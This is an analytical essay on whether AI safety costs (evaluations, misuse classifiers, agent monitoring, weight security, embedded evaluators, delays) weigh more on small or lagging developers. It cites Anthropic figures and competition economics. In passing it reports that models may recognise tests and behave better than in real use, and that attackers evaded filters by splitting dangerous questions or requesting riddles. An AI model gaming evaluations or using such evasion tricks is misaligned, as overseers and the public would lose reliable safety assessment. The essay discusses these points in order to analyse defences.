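# Whether fixed safety costs fall harder on smaller and lagging AI developers

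## The question, the terms and the rival claims

Companies that build large AI models also work to make them safe. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also train the models to refuse harmful requests, monitor how customers use them, guard the model files against theft and publish reports on what they found. A developer's *safety cost* is the money, computing power, staff time and delay that this work involves. California and New York have made some of the work a legal duty. A developer's *compliance cost* is the part of its safety cost, including paperwork, that it bears only because a law requires it.

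One law can therefore cost two developers very different amounts. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, endorsed California's SB 53, saying the bill would formalise what it and many other leading companies already did, such as publishing a safety framework or, before releasing a powerful model, a risk summary. A company in that position has a large safety cost but a small compliance cost. A company that had done none of this work would incur nearly all of its safety cost because of the law.

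The claim is that much of the cost of safety work is the same whatever the developer's size, so it falls harder on smaller companies and on those that have fallen behind. People who make this claim usually also predict that either the rules will force such companies out of the market or the companies will be tempted to skip the work.

### Kinds of cost

A *fixed cost* does not change with how much a developer sells or how many people use its models. Writing a safety framework is a fixed cost because the document costs the same to write for a thousand users as for a hundred million. A *variable cost* rises with use, such as the cost of running a safety filter on every request.

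In a hypothetical example, a safety programme costs $100 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.2% for one with $50 billion. By contrast, a filter that adds 1% to each developer's cost of answering a request gives neither an advantage.

The smaller developer's disadvantage in this calculation depends entirely on the assumption that both developers need the same safety programme. If the larger one had to spend $10 billion on safety because it runs more products and more dangerous models, its share would also be 20% and the disadvantage would vanish. The dispute is therefore about how much of the safety cost is fixed.

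Some costs fit neither category. A developer that tests every new model before release pays a *per-release cost*, which recurs with each model and does not depend on the number of users. If the tests cost $5 million per model (again an invented figure), a small company with ten releases a year pays $50 million, while a company with a hundred times the customers but only two releases pays $10 million.

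The last distinction is between money already spent and *avoidable costs*, which a developer can still escape by not doing the work. Money spent building a test last year is gone, so it gives nobody a reason to quit or cut corners now. The cost of running that test on the next model is avoidable, so it can influence a decision. A developer can drop the test and keep selling its models unless the law requires the test, in which case the only lawful way to avoid the cost is to stop making the models that the law covers.

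### Small is not the same as lagging

People in this debate often use "smaller" and "behind" together, though the words describe different things. A *small developer* has little revenue or budget. A *lagging developer* has a best model less capable than the leader's, regardless of its budget. The frontier is the highest capability that anyone has reached, and a *leading developer* is at or near it. Four invented developers, each facing the same $100 million programme, show how widely size and capability can diverge.

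| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI budget | Programme as share of revenue | Programme as share of AI budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and leading | $50 billion | $30 billion | 0.2% | 0.33% |
| Large and lagging (a big firm with a weak AI division) | $50 billion | $5 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| Small and lagging | $500 million | $1 billion | 20% | 10% |
| Small but leading in a niche (an investor-funded specialist in, say, protein design) | $100 million | $2 billion | 100% | 5% |

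As a share of revenue, the fixed safety cost is by far the highest for the niche specialist and equal for the two large firms. As a share of budget, it is highest for the small laggard, and six times as high for the weak division of the big firm as for the large leader. The right measure depends on the question. Revenue matters for whether a business can support itself in the long run, while budget better reflects the pressure on a manager when safety staff and model training compete for the same money this year.

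Ranking developers by capability gives a third answer, because capability affects how dangerous the model is, how much safety work the developer can copy from those ahead, and how strongly it may be tempted to save time. The large lagging developer can easily pay for the tests. If it skips them, it does so to save time, and a subsidy or an exemption for small companies would not change that. Evidence that a rule hurt firms with few employees therefore does not apply directly to lagging developers, nor does a theory about runners-up in a race apply directly to small ones.

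In practice, too, developers with similar capability can have very different revenue. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a conservative American blog, placed a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. It also put the price of Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) as low as one-thirtieth of their American rivals' price. If that is roughly right, a developer close to the frontier could earn as little as a thirtieth of a rival's revenue from the same amount of use. A fixed cost could then be up to thirty times as large a share of its revenue.

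### The alignment tax

AI researchers had a term for part of this cost before lawmakers took an interest. An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend, and the *alignment tax* is the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Wiktionary traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which the computer scientist Paul Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had described the cost in terms of time in a 2017 essay, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which is on the reading list of the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page.

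The word "tax" is a little misleading, since no government collects it and much of it is not money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. The article places the likely tax somewhere between these extremes. Christiano distinguished two responses. Developers or governments can find the will to bear the tax, or researchers can reduce it by making the methods developers already use easier to align.

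The alignment tax and safety costs overlap but are not the same. An outside audit is a safety cost because it pays for showing that a model is safe, but it does not make the model more aligned. The alignment tax can also take the form of lost performance, which, unlike the cost of the $100 million programme, is not proportionally smaller for a larger developer. If alignment makes a model 2% worse at its job, the model is 2% worse whether its maker earns millions or billions. The commercial effect of that loss depends on how close the nearest competitor is, and so on whether the developer is leading or lagging.

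### Raising rivals' costs

The other borrowed idea, from the economics of competition, is that a company can weaken its competitors by raising their costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that this is cheaper than cutting prices below cost until competitors give up. A company that prices below cost loses money itself, often faster than its competitors do.

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. If the dominant firm raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), the fringe firms cut their output, and the dominant firm can sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. Its own costs may rise as well. This is profitable if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does. The gain is larger when customers cannot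 easily do without the product, because a given cut in supply then raises the price further. No firm has to leave the market, and the dominant firm has no early losses to recover. Salop and Scheffman listed boycotts, exclusive contracts, product standards and government regulation as possible methods. A mandatory standard, they wrote, "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator."

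A fixed safety cost does not fit the main part of that model because it does not change marginal cost. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, addressed this case and showed that a firm can gain by raising every firm's fixed costs equally, including its own. For example, suppose that each firm in a market earns $400 million before fixed costs if there are two firms, $225 million if there are three and $144 million if there are four (invented numbers that follow a textbook model of competition). With fixed costs of $150 million, the market holds three firms. Each makes a profit of $75 million, and a fourth would lose money. One of the three then secures a rule that raises every firm's fixed costs to $225 million. Three firms can no longer make a profit, so one leaves, and the remaining two make $175 million each. The firm that secured the rule pays $75 million more in fixed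 costs, but its profit rises by $100 million.

This works because firms gain more from losing a competitor when there are fewer of them. In the example, going from four firms to three adds $81 million to each remaining firm's earnings, and going from three to two adds $175 million. Hviid and Olczak showed that most standard models of competition among a few firms have this property. Their result also requires that firms can avoid the fixed costs by leaving the market, and that the firm that raised the costs stays in it. Size plays no part in the basic version, where all the firms are identical. Higher fixed costs can therefore reduce the number of firms even when they take the same share of revenue from each, which is a separate mechanism from the difference between 20% and 0.2% above.

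### Three positions

The first view is that safety rules protect established companies. R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* that fixed costs fall harder on small firms. A $2 million compliance burden is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 20% for a startup that earns $10 million. R Street's AI example is OpenAI, whose leadership argued for licensing before Congress in 2023. The institute accepts that established firms can sincerely want safety and still prefer rules they are equipped to meet. It mainly objects to laws that prescribe monitoring systems, reporting processes and compliance staff, and would prefer clear standards of liability for harm. In *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, it adds that such rules come about because lawmakers lack expertise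 and turn to the firms they mean to regulate, and that the resulting safeguards also keep competitors out.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* is much harsher. It attacks the plan that Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as chief executive of Anthropic. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek similar terms with authoritarian states. The magazine predicts burdens that only "deep-pocketed and established players" could meet, and suspects that freely available models may be the real target. Its separate cartel argument is that AI companies lose money because they must keep outspending each other, and that an agreed slowdown would let them spend less without fear of being overtaken. That would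 help incumbents even if outside evaluation cost them nothing.

Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, shares the worry about a cartel but little else in this argument. He told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many people in the industry hold their views on safety "very genuinely", but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper models and should not be allowed to form "a safety cartel". He is troubled by who writes the rules, but does not conclude that there should be fewer of them. He points to the European Union's AI Act as an example to follow, and wants competition law and interoperability requirements alongside it.

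The second position is that leaders carry most of the burden. Its most prominent holder is Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whom the first camp accuses. The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power* reported his August 2026 reply to the investor Gavin Baker, who had suggested spreading AI capabilities widely in place of regulation that concentrates them. Amodei called this a "false choice". Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies below certain thresholds, and it favours stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. He argued that such rules could help challengers catch up. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also uses a threshold, making outside testing mandatory only for models above a certain level of computing power. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would attach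 the duties to large developers instead of to particular models.

Part of this position does not depend on law. Dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable models, so the leading developer has to work out how to handle them first, and others can follow its example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes safety methods that other companies can adopt once someone has published them, and calls the wider pattern a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon take an interest in it. Amodei argues from this that a careful leader makes the whole industry safer. The claim that followers also pay less for their safety work is a further inference, though a small one.

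The two camps disagree about where the thresholds sit. Amodei maintains that the regulation he supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air quotes that line next to an objection that Anthropic's own draft legislation sets the threshold at about a hundredth of the computing power behind today's frontier models, low enough to cover companies well behind the frontier. The camps also interpret Anthropic's remark about SB 53 in opposite ways. Anthropic holds that a law requiring what careful companies already do stops others from gaining by doing less, whereas a reader of Salop and Scheffman would see a standard that costs its sponsor almost nothing.

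The third position can accept the first camp's facts. Safety rules may leave fewer developers in the market, but on this view that may be a gain, because a crowded race is dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) states the premise that fierce competition may lead frontier companies to sacrifice safety for the next product. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* reports that some people would prefer a single leading company. A cautious company with a clear lead could take its time, whereas several leaders might each cut corners to get ahead.

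Neither work defends heavy compliance costs for small firms. The position combines their worry about racing with the first camp's prediction about market structure, and people tend to imply this view more than argue for it. It concerns the number of companies at or near the front, so a rule that removed only small developers far behind would do little to reduce racing. AI Impacts is unsure whether the incentives in AI amount to a race. Its argument requires only that developers believe they are in one, since that belief could be enough to make them hurry.

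## What safety work costs, and which parts are fixed

All three positions depend on how the cost of safety work changes with a developer's size and with the capability of its models. A simple formula keeps those two influences apart:

yearly safety cost = F + n·e(K) + v·Q

F is the cost of the standing programme, which a developer pays even in a year without a new model. The programme includes research staff, security and the written safety framework. The developer makes n releases in the year, and each has a safety cost of e(K), which depends on the model's capability, K. Each use of a model costs v in safety work, such as filtering the request, and Q is the number of uses.

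Dividing by revenue turns this into a burden. A developer that charges a price p for each use earns p·Q, so safety work takes this share of its revenue:

(F + n·e(K)) / (p·Q) + v/p

A large developer has an advantage only in the first part, because it spreads the same costs over more sales (a bigger Q). The second part, v/p, doesn't depend on size, though it doubles for a developer that charges half the price. Leading developers are at a disadvantage in e(K) if stronger models need more expensive testing.

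Suppose (all numbers invented) that two developers each need a standing safety programme costing $60 million and spend 1% of revenue on filters. The small laggard earns $500 million and makes four releases, each with a safety cost of $2 million. It spends $73 million on safety, or 14.6% of revenue. The large leader earns $50 billion and makes eight releases, each with a safety cost of $30 million. It spends $800 million, or 1.6%. To match the laggard's share, the leader would have to spend about $840 million on safety per release, over 400 times what the laggard spends. A leader with a hundred times the revenue can therefore easily account for most of the safety spending in dollars, but it is quite hard for that spending to be a larger share of its revenue than the laggard's.

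The first real figure needed to replace the invented ones is a developer's total safety spending. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed that September. The company called the work "resource-intensive" and told investors it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. However, it has published figures for several of the components.

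### Research and training

Alignment research requires spending on salaries and on computing power for experiments. Neither expense depends on the number of customers, so the research is part of the fixed cost, F. It is an unusual fixed cost, though, because the developer chooses how much research to do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the computing power the company uses for AI research goes to safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share was about 6% in a sample week in July, and 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic considers both figures conservative, since work that helps safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. It also conceded, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude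 now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on human experts than on chips.

Anthropic's safety research may have used about $220 million of computing power in 2025. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company had operating expenses of $12.65 billion that year, including $7.33 billion for the computing power to train and run its models. The estimate assumes that half of the computing bill was for research and that the July 2026 share already applied in 2025. Both assumptions are guesses, and the estimate leaves out salaries.

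The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research computing, not a fixed amount that every developer must spend. A developer with $100 million of research computing could also devote 6% to safety. Its burden would be no heavier than Anthropic's, but it would have $6 million to spend where Anthropic had perhaps $220 million. The smaller company is at a disadvantage only if making a model safe takes some minimum amount of research, whatever the budget. People who say safety costs are mostly fixed assume such a minimum, and a compute share from one company cannot confirm it.

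Anthropic's growth shows how quickly a fixed safety cost can shrink relative to revenue. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A hypothetical safety programme costing $100 million every half-year would have fallen from 8.3% of revenue to 0.6%. Anthropic has presumably expanded its programme in that time. Its total safety spending in both periods would show how much of the cost stayed fixed.

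Staff numbers give a second, cruder measure. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that by late November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of people from model training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100 to those areas. These figures count transfers, so they don't show the total size of the safety staff. If each person costs $1 million a year in pay and equipment (an invented figure), 100 people cost $100 million. That is 0.8% of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses and 10% of a $1 billion budget. Anthropic also loses the work these people would otherwise have done to make models more capable.

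Developers repeat safety training for each new model, so it belongs in e(K). The computing cost rises roughly in proportion to both the model's size and the number of training examples, some of which people have to write or check. Business Today reported that Anthropic has been reviewing its training data to improve alignment.

This component is hard to separate from ordinary product development. The same examples can teach a model to follow instructions and to decline dangerous ones, and a company would pay for the instruction-following training anyway. Under Anthropic's accounting rule, training that serves both purposes equally counts as capability work. A company with a different rule could report a much larger safety share for the same work.

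### Testing before release

Older dangerous-capability evaluations mostly consisted of questions with graded answers. Many current ones give the model tools and let it work through a task step by step, as an *agent*, until it succeeds or quits.

An agent test costs roughly the number of tasks, times the attempts per task, times the cost per attempt, plus the cost of the people who design the tasks and check the results. None of these depends on how many customers the developer has. The cost per attempt does depend on capability, because a stronger model can keep working productively for longer. For 200 tasks with ten attempts each, computing costs $10,000 at $5 an attempt and $1 million at $500 an attempt. These prices are invented to illustrate why e(K) should rise, and can't be used to estimate how fast.

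Rare faults make testing even more expensive. A tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, and about 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000. A developer whose model could do serious damage has reason to look for the rarer fault, while a developer with a weaker model may reasonably stop at the more common one.

Capable models can also undermine safety tests by recognising them and behaving better than they would in real use. Wang and Soni quoted Anthropic's warning that models may be aware of evaluations, which is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Testers then have to build more realistic tests or examine the model's internal workings, and both take skilled labour. Developers whose models are too weak to recognise a test can skip this expense.

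Laggards also benefit from timing. A company that reaches a given capability a year after the leader can usually buy the computing power for the same tests more cheaply, and it may be able to reuse tests that others have published. So e(K) should be highest for whoever reaches K first.

The number of releases, n, matters as much as the cost of each. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is part of staying at the frontier. It launched three models in seven weeks, one on 22 September 2026 and two on 9 November. A developer can limit the cost by running the full set of tests only on models clearly more capable than the last.

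### Filters on customers' use

A misuse filter, or *classifier*, is a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Its running cost rises with every request, so it belongs in v·Q. The published data on this cost are unusually good. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the cost of filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

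The company's early system used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer. It added 23% to the computing cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of customers' requests. Attackers got around it by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model answer in riddles.

The researchers first tried a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. It caught more attacks but cost about 50% more than the older system. They then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, which passed on only the tenth of the traffic that it flagged as suspicious. If running the large classifier on all traffic would cost a dollar, the small one costs 33 cents and the large one costs 10 cents. Along with newer models and better engineering, this made it 5.4 times cheaper to check requests and answers together.

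The largest saving came from a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces internally while writing an answer, so it adds almost no cost. In the final system, one probe screens all traffic, and a second probe works with a conventional classifier to check the suspicious part. This system was more than 40 times cheaper than the classifier that read everything, and it flagged only 0.05% of traffic.

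Cunningham and colleagues report savings relative to other filters, so comparing their result with the original 23% requires an estimate. If the 23% also held for the older system in their comparison, the intermediate classifier added about 35% to the cost of running the model, and the final one adds a little under 1%. These figures depend on the size of the model behind the filter. A conventional classifier costs the same to run whatever model it guards, so it is a larger share of the cost of a cheaper model. This is the v/p problem from the formula, and it affects companies that compete on price.

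Cheap filters have shifted the cost of safety from running the filters towards developing them. Somebody has to design the probes, train them and attack the finished system to see whether it holds. Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours on the attacks, which comes to about $340,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, but the research behind the system surely cost far more. Each probe also depends on the internals of one particular model, so a developer must train a new probe for each release.

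Suppose that developing such a system costs $20 million, and that a large developer spends $10 billion a year running its models while a small one spends $100 million. With the old filter, both paid 23% of that spending. The new one costs 0.9% plus development, so the large developer pays about $110 million, or 1.1%, and the small one pays $20.9 million, or 20.9%. The large developer's filtering bill falls by 95% and the small one's by 9%. The new filter therefore puts the small developer at a disadvantage that the old one did not, unless it can copy the design without paying for the research.

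### Monitoring AI inside the company

Developers increasingly use AI agents for research and engineering, and someone has to check what the agents do. Soni reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor screened every action before the agent took it. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000 in total.

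A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged one or two in every thousand. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers, according to Business Today. If each took two hours, the reviews would take 100 hours a week, which is less than three full-time jobs, so most of the cost must be in the automatic screening.

The cost of monitoring a developer's own AI agents is variable, but it rises with how much the developer uses them and has little to do with sales. A company with few customers and heavily automated research could spend a lot on monitoring. For now, this cost probably falls most heavily on leading developers, because they have the most capable agents and so the most reason to use and monitor them.

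### Guarding the weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its filters. Protecting them is mostly a fixed cost, because a thief needs only one copy, however many customers the developer has.

Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive model weights and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Business Today reported. It is also replacing some outside software with its own. This information comes from the company and doesn't include prices. At an assumed three hours per fix, the fixes would take 54,000 hours, or about 27 years of work for one person. If AI agents did most of the work, people spent much less time on it.

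This cost rises with a model's capability and a company's size. A more capable model attracts better-equipped thieves, so the F in the formula should really rise with K. A larger company has more computers, employees and suppliers, each of which could give an intruder a way in. A firm of fifty people has less to secure, but it still needs specialists who could earn more elsewhere.

A developer that publishes its weights avoids most of these costs. It no longer has to guard the weights after release, and it can't filter requests on other people's computers. Many of the cheaper challengers in the previous section publish their weights, so part of their cost advantage comes from not having this safety work to do, though their models may be less safe without it.

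### Outside evaluators and documentation

The largest sum Anthropic has attached to a safety activity is for *embedded evaluators*, the outsiders with employee-like access that Amodei proposed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would do this work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for it.

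Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership, according to the announcement. The American Conservative described this as Anthropic "paying" Accenture $1 billion, but Anthropic did not present the sum as a fee. Some money does go to Accenture, because Anthropic is funding its work directly for now, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported. The $1 billion is expected future spending, so it should not be counted as a cost Anthropic has already borne.

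If the spending were spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year. That is about 0.6% of its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate, but it would be 40% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year. A small developer would not have to repeat the whole investment, though, because the partnership is not exclusive. Accenture can work for other companies, which would pay for evaluators' time.

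Who pays for safety work could matter more than its total cost. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was discussing a pilot at Anthropic that would use METR's own resources. In the long run, Anthropic wants governments or a pooled fund to finance the work. If companies' contributions to that fund rose with their revenue, an evaluation that costs the same everywhere would no longer be a fixed cost for the company being evaluated.

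The company would still have to accommodate the evaluators. On the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the leading companies have not quite delivered the employee-like access they promised, because protecting their trade secrets from the evaluators was "expensive and annoying". That cost is probably higher for a leading developer, which has more secrets that rivals would want. Embedded evaluators stay all year, so their cost belongs mainly in F, while the cost of an outside firm that tests one model and leaves recurs with each release.

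Documentation has a fixed part and a per-release part. A developer writes its safety framework once and revises it occasionally, but it writes a risk report for each important model. Writing a report should cost much less than running the tests it describes, and a total of safety costs should include those tests only once. Anthropic wrote a second framework for SB 53 alongside its existing policy, which is a small example of a compliance cost on top of a safety cost.

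More detailed records would cost more. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours, user, model and data for all their computing work, then publish how much went to capability research. The software for such a log would cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had cut capability research from 66% of its computing to 20%, as in their hypothetical example, but probably too coarse to check a safety share that is itself only 6%.

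The components divide as follows.

| Component | Type of cost | Rises mainly with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Fixed | Amount of research the developer chooses | Anthropic's estimate for one week |
| Safety training | Per-release | Model size and number of releases | Partly within the same estimate |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Per-release | Capability and rarity of the faults | Invented prices only |
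| Misuse filters | Variable, after fixed development | Customers' use | Measurements by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Variable | The developer's own use of AI | Anthropic's counts, without prices |
| Security of weights | Fixed | Capability and number of internal systems | Anthropic's counts, without prices |
| Embedded evaluators | Fixed | Depth of access | Planned investment by Anthropic and Accenture |
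| Documentation | Fixed and per-release | Number of releases and detail of records | Description, without prices |

Most components of safety cost do not rise with sales, which supports the first half of the claim, but the evidence for how large they are is much weaker. Every measured figure in the table comes from Anthropic, a large leading developer that benefits from a reputation for safety and has no obvious reason to understate its effort. Figures from one company at one date also can't show how costs vary with size or capability. That would require the same figures from a small developer and from a large one that is behind.

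### The cost of delay

Safety work also takes time, which the formula leaves out because the developer pays nobody for waiting. The cost is the extra revenue the new model would have earned during the delay. Anthropic's revenue was about $630 million a week in the first half of 2026. If a new model would have added 10% to that (an invented figure), a six-week delay costs about $380 million. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the same calculation gives $6 million. Each loses a little over 1% of its yearly revenue, so being larger brings no advantage here, though being ahead in the race does.

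On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay *pretraining*, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. In his post, which Common Dreams reproduced, he said the delay was meant to improve the model's security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

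If a developer with a three-month (13-week) lead waits six weeks while its competitors do not, and the wait delays its release by the same amount, its lead shrinks by 46%, to seven weeks. With a lead of only five weeks, it would fall a week behind. With a lead of six to 12 months, the same delay would cut the lead by between a ninth and a quarter.

If a developer 13 weeks behind the leader delays a release by six weeks and the leader does not, the gap grows to 19 weeks. How much this hurts the developer depends on what its customers pay for. Suppose the leader releases a new generation every 26 weeks. The follower normally matches each generation 13 weeks late and then has 13 weeks on equal terms before the next one, but the delay cuts that to seven. A developer 22 weeks behind has only four weeks on equal terms, so the same delay eliminates them. If a developer sells mainly on low price,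 however, its customers may hardly notice the delay.

Developers also lose more progress to a delay when their models are improving faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay means losing about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have meant the year before.

It is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and the company used the time to move staff to safety projects. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and can't check the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. The author still believes that some delay occurred,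 because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not see it as an expensive setback. Tech Trenches cautions that the rise is weak evidence, however, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Holding back a finished model is probably more expensive than starting the next one late, because the developer has already paid for the training and could be selling the result. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had likely lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. In November the company also paused the general release of some new advanced models until its defences against misuse improved. Amodei spoke of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic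 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. His estimate of the lost lead is the most direct evidence of how much a developer loses by delaying, but he has the strongest interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices.

Delay is also the easiest safety cost to avoid. A company that has built a secure computing centre recovers little of the money by abandoning it, but it saves a week for every week of waiting it skips.

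Some delays would fall almost entirely on leaders. Anthropic is trying out a rule that it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research into more capable models until 14 days after training it. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. A leader that trained two such models a year would spend 120 to 180 days without its best research tool, though it could still use the previous model. If the law compared each new model with the best one anywhere, a lagging developer could use its new models immediately and would gain time on the leader. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, a lagging developer that made a large jump to catch up would also have to wait.

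## How safety work passes from one developer to another

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that each developer pays for its whole safety programme, but a developer that arrives later may not have to. A *spillover* is a benefit that one developer's safety work gives to others who did not pay for it. If spillovers are large, lagging developers pay less because they can use work that the leaders have already paid for.

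There are good economic reasons to expect spillovers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that they are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for tangible ones, and that safety research produces mostly intangible results. Finding out that a method works is expensive, but reusing the finding costs almost nothing. The paper also concludes that a company that pays the whole upfront cost while its competitors share the benefit will probably do too little research, which leaves less for followers to copy.

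The history of the seat belt shows that sharing safety work saves other companies only part of the cost. In 1959 Volvo effectively gave away the design of the three-point seat belt, as Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation*. Other carmakers could skip the research, but they still had to fit belts in every car they built.

### Published training methods

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published, gives a model a written list of principles to follow, and a second model judges how well it keeps to them. A developer that adopts the method later from the published description avoids the cost of the failed experiments behind it. It still has to choose its principles, run the training on its own model and check that the training worked.

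The misuse filter in the previous section shows how much this might save. The small developer spent $20.9 million on it, of which $20 million was for development. Suppose $15 million of that went on finding a design that works, and $5 million on training the probes and attacking the finished system. If the developer copied a published design instead, it would pay $5.9 million, or 5.9% of what it spends on running its models. That is down from 20.9%, but still over five times the large developer's 1.1%.

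Training data can pass between developers even more completely than methods, because a follower can use the same examples without having to write them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) treats safety as a public good and warns that developers will be tempted to let others collect the data that improves safety. It proposes a public data trust that would support the production of such data and make it freely available. The proposal assumes that a developer falls behind by spending time on safety data, but the paper calls this uncertain because customers may prefer the safer product.

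These savings depend on leaders publishing their methods. A leader may keep a method secret because it is commercially valuable or because a full description would help attackers. If leaders publish a method a year after they first need it, a developer six months behind will need it before it is published, while a developer two years behind will have it in time. The developers furthest behind therefore save the most.

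### Open testing tools

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is the best current example of a shared tool. It uses an AI agent to hold long conversations with the model under test in invented scenarios, and looks for behaviour such as deception. The first tests covered 14 leading models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

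Anthropic has kept paying to improve the AI testing tool Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 new scenarios and changes that make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. In May 2026 the company handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A small developer can therefore download much the same tool that a leader uses on its own products. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* lists Petri next to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open framework for writing and running tests.

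Even free testing tools take money and work to use. Dish, an add-on Anthropic built for Petri 3.0, tests a model with its real standing instructions and the real software around it. This makes the tests more realistic, but each developer has to supply its own set-up, pay for the computing, and have people read the results and fix the problems found.

Free tasks save a developer a larger share of its testing costs if its model is weak. In the earlier example of 200 tasks with ten attempts each, suppose that designing the tasks costs $1 million. For a weak model, at $5 an attempt, free tasks cut the bill by 99%, from $1.01 million to $10,000. For a strong model, at $500 an attempt, they cut it by half, from $2 million to $1 million. The leading developer saves that much only if someone has already written tasks hard enough for its model, and often nobody has.

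Public tests also become less reliable over time. Their scenarios can end up in training data, and a model may then do well because it has seen them before. A careful follower therefore also needs some private tests, which it can't download.

### Warnings about attacks and accidents

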